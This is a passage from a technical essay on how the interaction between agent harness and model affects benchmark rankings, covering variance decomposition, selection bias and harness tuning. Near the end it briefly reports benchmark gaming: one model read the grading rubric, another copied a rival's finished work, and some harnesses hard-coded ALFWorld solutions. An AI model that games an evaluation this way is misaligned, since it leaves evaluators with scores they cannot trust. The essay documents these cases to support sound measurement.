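where $\mu$ is the average over all the pairings. The main effect of the model, $a_m$, is how far its average over the harnesses lies above or below $\mu$. The main effect of the harness, $b_h$, is the same for the harness's average over the models. The interaction, $c_{mh}$, is the part of the score that neither average explains. For two models $A$ and $B$ in the same harness,

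$$y_{Ah}-y_{Bh} = (a_A-a_B)+(c_{Ah}-c_{Bh})$$

The harness's main effect cancels, so a harness that helps or hurts every model equally can't change their order. Only interaction can.

A harness can change scores enormously without any interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite these scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that tests many agents on shared benchmarks. They come from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified:

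| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% |

Both models lose 34 points in the second harness, and Claude leads by 22 points in each. With only 50 tasks, the identical lead is partly luck, but a team choosing between these two models would make the same choice with either harness.

Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

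| | OpenHands | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% (36 tasks) | 30% (19 tasks) | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% (31 tasks) | 60% (38 tasks) | 55% |
| Average | 53% | 45% | 49% |

The main effect of the harness is small here, since the two harnesses' averages are only 8 points apart. GPT leads by 11 points on average, but the interaction shifts the gap by 19 points, toward Claude in OpenHands and toward GPT in Pi. Because this shift is larger than GPT's average lead, the order reverses: Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands, and GPT leads by 30 in Pi. If GPT had led by 25 points on average, the same interaction would have changed the size of its lead but not the order.

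### Five models in four harnesses

Li and colleagues tested 22 pairings of a model and a harness on three benchmarks each, which they count as 66 configurations. Five models ran in OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen. Claude also ran in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 4, TUA-Bench (120 general computer tasks) and ALE-CLI (99 professional computer tasks). Every harness requested high reasoning effort and otherwise mostly kept its defaults. openJiuwen has no ready-made coding agent, so the researchers assembled one from its components and, on two of the benchmarks, added a message about the remaining time. The scores count only one run per task, so they don't show how much a rerun would have changed them.

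The numbers of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks passed, out of 63, were:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A team that screened the models in OpenHands would have ranked Claude first, while a team that used DeepSeek Harness or Pi would have ranked it third, behind GLM. No harness would have put Kimi or DeepSeek in the top three.

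The reversal between Claude and GPT is less certain than it looks. If the four samples are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap in OpenHands is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.571\times 0.429}{63}+\frac{0.492\times 0.508}{63}} = 0.089$$

or 8.9 points. Claude's lead of 7.9 points is less than one standard error, so it could easily be luck. GPT's lead of 30 points in Pi is about 3.6 standard errors. Between the two harnesses the gap changes by 38 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{8.9^2+8.5^2}$, or 12.2 points, so the change is about 3.1 standard errors.

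The evidence that the harness changes the gap between the two models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reverses their order. The results are also consistent with GPT being slightly better than Claude in OpenHands and far better in Pi.

The 38-point change is also the largest of the 60 that the table allows (ten pairs of models times six pairs of harnesses). Multiplying its p-value of 0.002 by 60 gives about 0.11, which isn't significant. But that p-value treats the samples as independent, which is too cautious because all four pairings attempted the same tasks. If their grades have a correlation of 0.45, as in the earlier paired example, the standard error falls to about 9 points and the change would be clearly significant even after the correction. The published results for each task would allow an exact calculation.

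Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over the next-best harness. Across the three, it did better in openJiuwen than in the next-best harness on 55 tasks and worse on 27. If the harnesses were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. For each of the other four models, the best harness varied by benchmark.

### The claim that the harness matters more

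Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They reason that the model receives only what the harness puts in its context. If a tool fails or the history fills with irrelevant text, the harness determines how soon the model gets evidence of the problem and whether it can recover. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't fix one that never appears in its context.

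Some of the paper's evidence comes from public leaderboards. On Morph's leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved to Claude Code. Morph sells a search tool for coding agents, and the paper also cites the company's report that adding this tool reversed the order of two models. Different teams produced these scores under different conditions, so the gaps may not come from the harness alone. An independent source, Epoch AI, reports that changing the harness shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

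The paper also includes a controlled experiment with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers picked three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built three harnesses. The minimal one resent the whole history, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one shortened the history, returned structured errors and retried. The full one also had the model check each step and could return to an earlier state. Averages over two runs were:

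| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models.

This ratio depends heavily on the design, because the researchers chose similar models and built very different harnesses. The experiment shows that a poor harness can lower scores more than a slightly weaker model would, but not how much two well-made harnesses typically differ.

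Nor does it show that the harness changes the order of the models. The paper counts six reversals among nine possible comparisons, but they rest on gaps of 0.5 to 5 points. On 100 tasks with two runs each, a paired gap typically has a standard error of about 4 points. Almost all of the harness effect in this table is a main effect, because every model improves from minimal to improved to full. The interaction that remains is about as large as ordinary run-to-run noise would produce. (The two runs of each pairing differed by at most one point, where about four would be typical, so the noise in this experiment may have been unusually low.)

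### Comparing a change of harness with a rerun

Most harness comparisons use one run per task, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured both effects. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran many of the model-harness pairs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result on about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

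Three pairs of harnesses were also compared for each of four models on a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of these 12 comparisons, the 90% interval excluded any difference above 5 points. Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, although Claude Code has long instructions and many tools and mini-SWE-agent has one tool.

There were two clear exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue answers that reach the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, over two runs. So models and harnesses interact here too, but on the larger set this never changed the order of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in all three harnesses, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and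 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With repeated runs averaged, the smallest gap between adjacent models was 2.5 points, and most gaps were much larger.

Liu and Han also cut off internet access during the runs. In early tests with access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs fetched the original fix from GitHub. If a team gives only some harnesses web access, it may measure which models can look up the answer.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in pass rate. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with one attempt per task for each combination of model and harness. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% to 46%. The largest difference was 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 18. With so few tasks, small measured differences are weak evidence that the harnesses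 are equally good.

Their more striking result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with either model. Part of that gap may come from differences in how tokens were counted, as they mention. Goose's reported total for Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is far too few if Goose resends its instructions and the history each turn, as harnesses normally do. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose. Other comparisons still found large cost differences. Running GPT on Terminal-Bench 4 cost Li and colleagues $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it passed five fewer tasks.

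*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether tasks chosen using results from some harnesses can rank agents in another. Ndzomga used published results from eight benchmarks to choose tasks that agents in other harnesses had passed 30% to 70% of the time. For agents in the harness left out of that choice, rankings on the chosen tasks closely matched rankings on the full benchmark, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.93. This suggests that a team that wants a shorter test can choose tasks in one harness and still separate agents in another. The paper is sometimes cited as evidence that rankings hold when the harness changes, but it compares two rankings from the same runs in the same harness, so it doesn't show whether Claude stays ahead of GPT when both change harness.

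### A pre-registered test on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, which require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each model attempted each question three times. The first harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a complete plan before acting.

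Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference. On the harder questions it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness, 28 points higher. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points across the three harnesses. The test for interaction was significant ($p$ < 0.0001). It treats a configuration's three attempts at the same question as more independent than they are, but $p$ would stay below 0.001 even if the test statistic were divided by three.

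Two problems make these numbers hard to interpret. First, ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other harnesses had, and it lacked their text editor, so comparisons with ReAct measure the combined effect of the tools and the harness structure. Second, only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, mainly because of a fault in how the software handled replies from Anthropic's servers. The fault mostly affected Claude models in the two more structured harnesses.

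The conclusion depends on whether the runs ended by the fault are excluded or counted as failures. The 28-point gap excludes them, and it shrinks to 14 points if they count as failures. With those runs excluded, Opus trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 13 points in ReAct but leads it by about 9 in the planner-actor-rater harness. If they count as failures, Opus trails in both harnesses. Neither treatment is clearly right, because the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, and questions that require this may be harder than the rest.

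Starace had also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. But within the Claude family, Opus, the strongest model, had the largest gap on the harder questions.

### Larger grids of models and harnesses

*Harness-Bench* covers more model-harness pairings than any of these studies. It tests ten models in seven harnesses, with one run of each pairing on each of 274 general work tasks. (Another 26 tasks involve images or other media.) The score gives partial credit for each completed part of the work. Nine models' scores varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across the harnesses, and Qwen3.8-27B's varied by 39 points.

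GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in six of the seven harnesses and was less than a point behind the leader in the seventh. The order of the other models was less stable, and Kimi K3 came ninth of ten in Claude Code but third in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore a fairly safe choice in any harness, but screening the models in Claude Code would have eliminated Kimi K3, while screening them in OpenCode would have made it a finalist.

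Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, repeated every task four times, with four models in four harnesses. Their results include the clearest reversal in any of these studies. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks that require planning over long contexts, the scores were:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 31% | 29% | 51% |
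| MiniMax M3 | 24% | 21% | 13% | 87% |

MiniMax leads DeepSeek by 36 points in Codex but trails it by 16 in Pi. These gaps are about 5.2 and 2.5 standard errors even if we assume a single run and independent samples, and the four repetitions make both more certain. However, this comparison was chosen from many in the paper because it is striking.

Kimi K2.7 had a different problem in the same study. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, it scored 70 in OpenCode but only 12 in both Pi and Codex. Almost all of the low-scoring runs ended normally, so checking for crashes and timeouts would not have revealed the problem. In 40% of the Pi runs, Kimi stated an action in its reasoning but never took it. These runs scored about the same as the other Pi runs, so the missing actions don't explain the low score.

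Smaller grids of models and harnesses can show many reversals in rank but provide very little evidence that the harness caused them. In Huyut's banking test, Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of four models in the harness with a reviewer and last in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. With 156 cases, the test for an interaction between model and harness gave a p-value of 0.07. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. One model's score varied by up to 27 points, or four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise of a single run at 13 points.

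### Why the studies disagree

The published tables are easier to compare if we split the variance of each table's scores into three parts: differences between the models' averages, differences between the harnesses' averages, and a remainder that contains both model-harness interaction and noise.

| Scores | Models × harnesses | Models | Harnesses | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 445 coding tasks | 4 × 3 | 94% | 2% | 4% |
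| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| The same, three best models only | 3 × 4 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 5 × 4 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| *Harness-Bench*, without the two locally run models | 8 × 7 | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the models vary in ability. On Terminal-Bench 4, differences between models account for 88% of the variance in scores when the table includes Kimi and DeepSeek, which passed few tasks in any harness, but 48% when those two are removed. A table of 40 models ranging from weak to strong will look stable when the harness changes, even if its top five change order.

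The quality of the harnesses matters in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately included a poor one, and HAL compared a harness built for coding with a general one. Liu and Han used three widely used products, each able to find, edit and test code. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19% with a minimal connection and 73% with a full one. If a harness does very badly with every model, the team should check its own setup first.

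Longer tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or leave a command hanging. Claude's scores in the four shared harnesses varied by 7 points on TUA-Bench, where tasks had a limit of 40 minutes, and by 27 on Terminal-Bench 4, where the limit was eight hours. GPT, GLM and Kimi also varied most on Terminal-Bench 4. Some of this variation is chance, because with 63 pass/fail tasks, noise between runs would typically spread the scores of four equally good harnesses by about 7 points. Difficulty alone also isn't enough to make one harness consistently better, since Liu and Han found no consistent leader even on tasks that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour.

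Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on the harness. Epoch AI saw larger effects on weaker models, and in *Harness-Bench* the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses. Starace's results for Claude Opus and Claude's results on Terminal-Bench 4 suggest the opposite. A strong model may be better at working around an awkward tool, but its score can also fall further when the harness ends runs that were going well.

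For a team that screens models in one harness, the interaction between model and harness is a second source of error, which adding tasks doesn't reduce. Suppose that model A scores 5 points higher than model B on average over the harnesses the team might use, and that the interaction shifts each model's score in each harness by an amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between the two models then has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{2}$, or 7.1 points, across harnesses. B would be the better model in about a quarter of harnesses, even with unlimited tasks. If the interaction had a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead, B would be better in about 1% of harnesses.

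Real values probably cover much of this range. After a rough allowance for noise, the standard deviation of the interaction is about 5 or 6 points on Terminal-Bench 4 and between 1 and 2 points for the hosted models in *Harness-Bench*. A team can't easily tell how large the interaction is for its own work. If two models each pass about 70% of 50 tasks, the change in their gap from one harness to another has a standard error of nearly 10 points, even with paired results. That change would have to reach about 19 points to be significant, so a small comparison can detect a mismatch like Kimi's in OpenHands but will miss most of the interactions that could reorder close finalists.

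## Pairing the leading models with harnesses

If the models rank differently in different harnesses, a team that picks its model before its harness may never test the best pair. Testing every model in every harness would solve this but is expensive, so the team has to decide which pairs to test.

### One harness, native harnesses or a grid

| Design | Question it answers | Runs for 40 models and 50 tasks |
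|---|---|---|
| One harness for all models | Which model does best in this harness? | 2,000 |
| Each model in its native harness | Which developer's product does best? | 2,000 |
| Grid of four harnesses | Which configuration does best, and does the order of the models change? | 8,000 |

SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard is a public example of the one-harness design. Its maintainers run all the models in the same small agent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

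The native design seems fairer, because each developer presumably builds its harness to suit its own models, but many models have no native harness. A native harness also isn't always the best one for its model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower there than in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra did better outside Codex on all three benchmarks, by 2.2 to 4.8 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro got its lowest score in DeepSeek's own harness on two of the three.

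These comparisons are a little unfair to the native harnesses, because they compare one score with the best of four. If all five harnesses were equally good for GPT, the best of the other four would still beat Codex by chance, by about 3.7 points on average across Terminal-Bench 4's 63 tasks, assuming the within-task variance of 0.08 used earlier. The measured gap was 4.8 points.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) points out that a team that has already chosen its model needs to compare only harnesses. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. It also tested both models in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from many providers. Comparing two harnesses on 50 tasks takes 100 runs per model. A later review found that the study had mishandled the harnesses' token counts, which affected its cost figures. A team should check the costs a harness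 reports against the provider's bill.

### How choosing the model first can miss the best pair

Take the scores from Li and colleagues, and suppose a team picks the top model in one of the four shared harnesses, then tries that model in every available harness, including its native one:

| Benchmark | Screening harness | Model selected | Its best score | Best score of any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
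| TUA-Bench | OpenHands | Claude | 68.9% in Claude Code | 68.9% |
| TUA-Bench | DeepSeek Harness, Pi or openJiuwen | GPT | 66.4% in openJiuwen | 68.9%, Claude in Claude Code |
| ALE-CLI | Any of the four | GPT | 58.5% in Pi | 58.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | OpenHands | Claude | 57.1% in OpenHands | 60.3%, GPT in Pi |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | DeepSeek Harness, Pi or openJiuwen | GPT | 60.3% in Pi | 60.3% |

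The team would miss the best pair in four of the 12 cases. No harness was a safe choice for screening. Screening with OpenHands would miss the best pair on Terminal-Bench 4, and screening with any of the other three would miss it on TUA-Bench.

The losses are small, at 2.5 points on TUA-Bench and 3.2 on Terminal-Bench 4, and the maxima are noisy because each is the highest of several scores from a single run per task. If runs on TUA-Bench vary as much as in the earlier examples, run-to-run variation alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of 3 or 4 points. On Terminal-Bench 4, the loss is two tasks. A rerun could easily produce a different best pair, so the table is better evidence that the outcome depends on the screening harness than that Claude Code with Claude is the best choice for TUA-Bench.

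Carrying two models forward would have helped, excluding the best pair in only one of the 12 cases, when the team screened in Pi on TUA-Bench and Claude came third, 0.6 points behind Kimi. But two out of five is a generous shortlist, and with 40 models many more candidates would compete for each place.

### A compromise for 40 models

A team can cover more of the grid without running all of it:

1. Run all 40 models on the 50 tasks in two dissimilar harnesses, which takes 4,000 runs.
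2. Carry forward the top three models in each harness. Some will usually be the same, so this gives five or six models.
3. Run those models in all four harnesses, which takes up to 1,200 more runs.

Whether this is worth the money depends on which kind of model the team fears missing. Suppose that true abilities and interactions both have a standard deviation of 5 points and that the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the rough chance that each of two good models reaches the final grid. The first is 12 points above the average model in both harnesses. The second is 15 points above it in one harness but average in the other. A team that screens in one harness is equally likely to have picked either harness.

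| Plan | Total runs | Equally good in both harnesses | Good in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness, top five models | 3,000 | 70% | 45% |
| One harness, top ten models | 4,000 | 90% | 55% |
| Two harnesses, top three in each | 5,200 | 70% | 75% |

A longer shortlist is the cheaper way to avoid losing a good model that scored low by chance, but it does little for a model that works badly in the screening harness. In *Harness-Bench*, Kimi K3 ranked ninth of ten in one harness and third in another, and only a second harness would catch a model like that. If the tasks are short and the harnesses well made, large interactions between model and harness are less likely, and the team should probably spend the money on the longer shortlist.

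The two screening harnesses should fail in different ways, because two with the same weakness would drop the same models. Vats and Golev found that each harness they tested had typical failures with both models. OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out, OpenHands runs tended to fail at verification or reach the turn limit, and Goose runs tended to fail through faulty reasoning. In the table from Li and colleagues, screening in OpenHands and any other harness, then carrying forward the leading model from each, finds the best model-harness pair on all three benchmarks. Screening in any two of the other harnesses misses that pair on TUA-Bench, because GPT led in both.

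One of the two can be a minimal harness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared Codex, OpenHands and Pi with the shell-only mini-SWE-agent, using four models and 58 chains of coding requests. None of the three raised any model's score, and in five of the 12 comparisons the 95% interval for the change in score was entirely below zero. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) reports a similar result for harnesses that direct a search for better solutions. Across 12 combinations of model and problem, no fixed harness was significantly better than a simple baseline, and the best harness varied.

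For the final grid, the team should rerun the finalists in the two screening harnesses rather than reuse their screening scores. Those scores include the lucky runs that helped the finalists qualify, so reusing them would make the two harnesses look better than the new ones.

If runs are expensive, the team can drop weak configurations early here too. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) applies successive halving to versions of a harness and keeps the original harness until the end as a reference. The *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a bandit method that works on a partly filled table of configurations and tasks.

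### One hundred and sixty candidates

Testing every model in every harness also inflates the top score more, because there are more chances for a lucky result. Forty models in four harnesses make 160 configurations. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score on 50 tasks would be too high by about 17 points, compared with 14 for 40 candidates. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the figures are about 12 and 10. In practice, adding harnesses probably increases the inflation by even less, because configurations of the same model are likely to share more of their errors than different models do.

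The effect on significance tests is larger. With 12,720 pairs of configurations, the strictest threshold in the Holm correction falls to 0.000004. To meet it, one configuration would need 19 wins and no losses against another, a lead of 38 points. The equivalent in the table of 40 models was 15 wins.

Even if you run only part of the grid, the count still includes the configurations eliminated before the final round. Six models in four harnesses make 24 configurations, but those six were chosen because they beat 34 other models. A resampling estimate of the excess therefore has to include the screening.

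### Editing the harness after reading failures

Once only a few finalists are left, a team usually reads the failed runs and adjusts the prompt or tools. This may improve the configuration, but scores on the same tasks will overstate the improvement.

Suppose a model passes 35 of 50 tasks, and the team edits the prompt and reruns the 15 failures. A task that the model passes with probability $p_i$ fails the first time and passes the second with probability $p_i(1-p_i)$. The average of that product across tasks is the within-task variance. If it is 0.08, about 50 × 0.08 = 4 of the failures turn into passes even if the edit does nothing. About four of the earlier passes would turn into failures if the team reran them too, but it doesn't, so the score seems to rise from 70% to 78%.

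Rerunning all 50 tasks removes that bias but not the noise. The difference between two runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times 0.08/50}$, or 5.7 points. A useless edit looks like an improvement nearly half the time, and when it does, the apparent gain averages about 4.5 points. A team that tries ten edits and keeps each one that seems to help will keep several that don't help.

Edits also favor the model whose failures the team read. If Claude forgets to run the tests and GPT doesn't, an instruction to run the tests helps only Claude, and GPT's own recurring mistake stays uncorrected. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) measured how well such changes transfer between models, using a program that builds harnesses for security tasks from a model's own runs. Each model gained most from the harness built for it. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points.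 The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points, but one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2.

Some harness improvements do carry over to other models and tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that a program developed from a bare shell using GPT-5.4's runs. Without further changes, the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used for development. On other tasks the gain was less than half as large, from 70.2% to 73.6%.

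Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no average gain on new tasks. They let a program revise a minimal harness on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. Three models averaged 63.2% on those 34 tasks both before and after the revision. With two runs per task, random variation between runs gives the change in this average a standard error of about 3 points, so they could have missed a real gain of a few points.

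The study also compared revising the harness with making more attempts. On all 89 tasks, the original harness scored 67.6% with one attempt, and the revised harness scored 69.7%. Making five attempts with the original harness and keeping one that passed the tests raised its score to 82.0%. When a team has tests that can recognize a correct result, extra attempts may be a better use of its money than weeks of work on the prompt. However, Wang and colleagues found large gains from revising the harness in long games, where the harness adapted to one game at a time and got detailed feedback.

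New tasks expose overfitting only if they are really different from the old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined harnesses developed on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On average, 89% of the gain came from exploiting the way the benchmark constructs its tasks. Some harnesses contained ready-made solutions, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model. Yet the gains on held-out tasks were almost as large as on the development tasks, which made the harnesses seem to work in general.

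The simplest way to keep the comparison fair is to leave the harness unchanged until the team has chosen a configuration. If the finalists need tuning first, the team should give each the same limit, say ten failed runs to read and three edits to try, and rerun every task after each edit. It helps to ask whether an edit would make sense to someone who had never seen the tasks. Adding a time limit to the shell would, but adding a hint about one database wouldn't.

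### When edits accumulate

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied a program that makes many such edits in a row. In each round, a small language model read four of its own failures and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The program kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one on a small selection set, which it reused in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the program never used.

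Most edits made the instructions worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were better than the version they would replace, depending on the model and the task. In a pre-registered test, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on a selection set of 16 questions than on the 600 held-out questions. The gap was about 7 points with 64 selection questions, which is close to the size of a typical team's eval set, and 1 to 5 points with 256.

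Part of the excess comes from the decision to accept an edit. Suppose an edit really lowers the score by one standard error, $e$. The measured change is then above zero about 16% of the time. In those cases, it overstates the true effect by

$$e\,\frac{\phi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53\,e$$

on average, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. On 50 tasks, with $e$ at 5.7 points, the team would record an average gain of 3 points from an edit that costs it 5.7.

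Instructions that were already good gained the least. When the loop started from competent instructions and used 16 selection questions, the reported gains on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but the held-out scores changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A team that tunes a mature harness such as Claude Code or Codex may be in a similar position, although Hu and Tang didn't test agents or code. They expect the problem to be larger when results also vary from run to run.

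Stricter rules for accepting edits didn't help overall. Requiring a significant result in McNemar's test made the program reject most of the useful edits along with the harmful ones. On a question-classification task, it ended 7 and 12 points behind the simple rule of keeping whatever scored higher. It worked better to measure the result separately by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. With only 25 confirmation tasks, the typical error would be about 9 points, so they could reveal a large false gain but not measure a small real one.

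Zhang and colleagues' correction for prompt searches also made it easier to tell whether tuning had helped. In 176 comparisons between tuned and default prompts, the best prompt's score on the questions used to select it led to the right conclusion 109 times, and the corrected score did 167 times. These counts somewhat exaggerate the correction's advantage, because the reference for the right conclusion weighted prompts the same way as the correction. The method also needs a separate set of tasks large enough to split in two, which a team with 75 tasks in total doesn't have.

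### Fabio Akita's coding benchmark

The programmer Fabio Akita has run into many of these problems with a public benchmark. It consists of one large task, building a chat application in the web framework Rails, and Akita grades each finished project out of 100. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026) ranks 24 models, most of which ran in OpenCode so that conditions would be the same.

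The shared harness didn't work equally well for all of them. OpenCode removed a field from DeepSeek V4 Pro's replies that DeepSeek's servers require in the next request, so only the first request succeeded. OpenCode then switched to Claude Opus 4.7 without reporting the error, and Opus wrote most of the files that earned DeepSeek its score of 69. In Claude Code, connected through a small adapter, DeepSeek scored 84 in one run and 89 in another. In the 89-point run, DeepSeek could also call a helper model but never did. Akita credits the helper's availability for the extra five points, but with one run of each, chance is at least as good an explanation.

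Regrading also changed scores. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* reports that GPT 5.5 fell from 96 to 85 when a second review found defects the first had missed. By comparison, two runs of Claude Fable 5 differed by one point, scoring 94 and 93. Akita advises readers to treat all the models above 90 as one group and choose among them on other grounds.

By the summer, 15 of the 40 results were in the top tier, and the leaders scored between 92 and 97 points. AkitaOnRails describes the replacement, version 2, which adds requirements such as streaming replies and conversations that survive a restart, and has the model review its own work, with points for honesty. Akita had found in May that Opus 4.7 wrote worse code in Claude Code than in OpenCode, and later moved most models to their native harnesses where these existed.

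Akita ran three models in both OpenCode and their native harnesses:

| Model | OpenCode | Native harness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 92 | 91 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 88 |

Akita attributes Gemini's gain to a provider bug that the native harness avoided, so the gain is weak evidence about the harness. Grok 4.3 seems to have needed the extra structure, although one run of each isn't enough to confirm that. The ranking uses the native score for all three, even though Grok 4.5 did slightly better in OpenCode. Choosing the harness by a rule like this avoids the extra selection that comes from taking the better of two scores.

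The leaders' scores stayed close together on the harder test. Fifteen of the 31 models in the new ranking scored 90 or more, and AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports 19 after five more models had run. Akita discarded two runs in that round. In one, Gemini 3.7 Flash had read the grading rubric and the report on its competitors. In the other, a local Qwen model had copied parts of another model's finished application from the same folder. Akita then moved all such material to where the models couldn't access it.

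The scores from the two versions can't be compared, as Akita says. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 58 points to 95, but the prompt, requirements, harness, checks and rubric all changed at once. Running Sonnet several times on the old test in Claude Code and several times on the new test in OpenCode would have shown how much of the rise came from the harness. A team that revises its eval set can do the same with two or three of its models, and should do so before retiring the old version.

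## Deciding between tied candidates and reporting the result

After the last round of tests, several configurations are usually too close to rank, but the team has to deploy one. Choosing a configuration and estimating how good it is are separate problems. The top score tends to be too high, so it's a poor estimate, but the configuration that got it can still be the best choice.

### The case for taking the top score

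Bahadur (1950) proved in *On a Problem in the Theory of k Populations* that if a team knows nothing about the candidates beforehand and tests them all equally, no impartial rule (one that ignores the candidates' names) beats always choosing the highest average. The proof assumes normally distributed measurements with equal variance. Bahadur also concluded that the usual significance tests are irrelevant to this problem. A team that has to deploy a candidate must choose one even when no difference is significant. Shrinkage doesn't change the choice either, because it keeps equally noisy scores in the same order.

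*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) gives a similar result for pass/fail data. Regret is the difference in ability between the best candidate and the one chosen. When all candidates have the same number of trials, choosing the one with the most successes minimizes the worst-case expected regret.

In the running example of 40 models, with a 5-point spread in true ability and independent errors, the top scorer is on average about 6.6 points better than a random pick and 4.2 points worse than the true best. Its score exceeds its true ability by much more than 4.2 points, but no other rule using the same scores would pick a better model on average.

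For two finalists, the team can calculate how much a wrong choice would cost. Let $m$ be the higher scorer's expected lead after shrinkage, and $s$ the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty about that lead. The expected loss from choosing the higher scorer is

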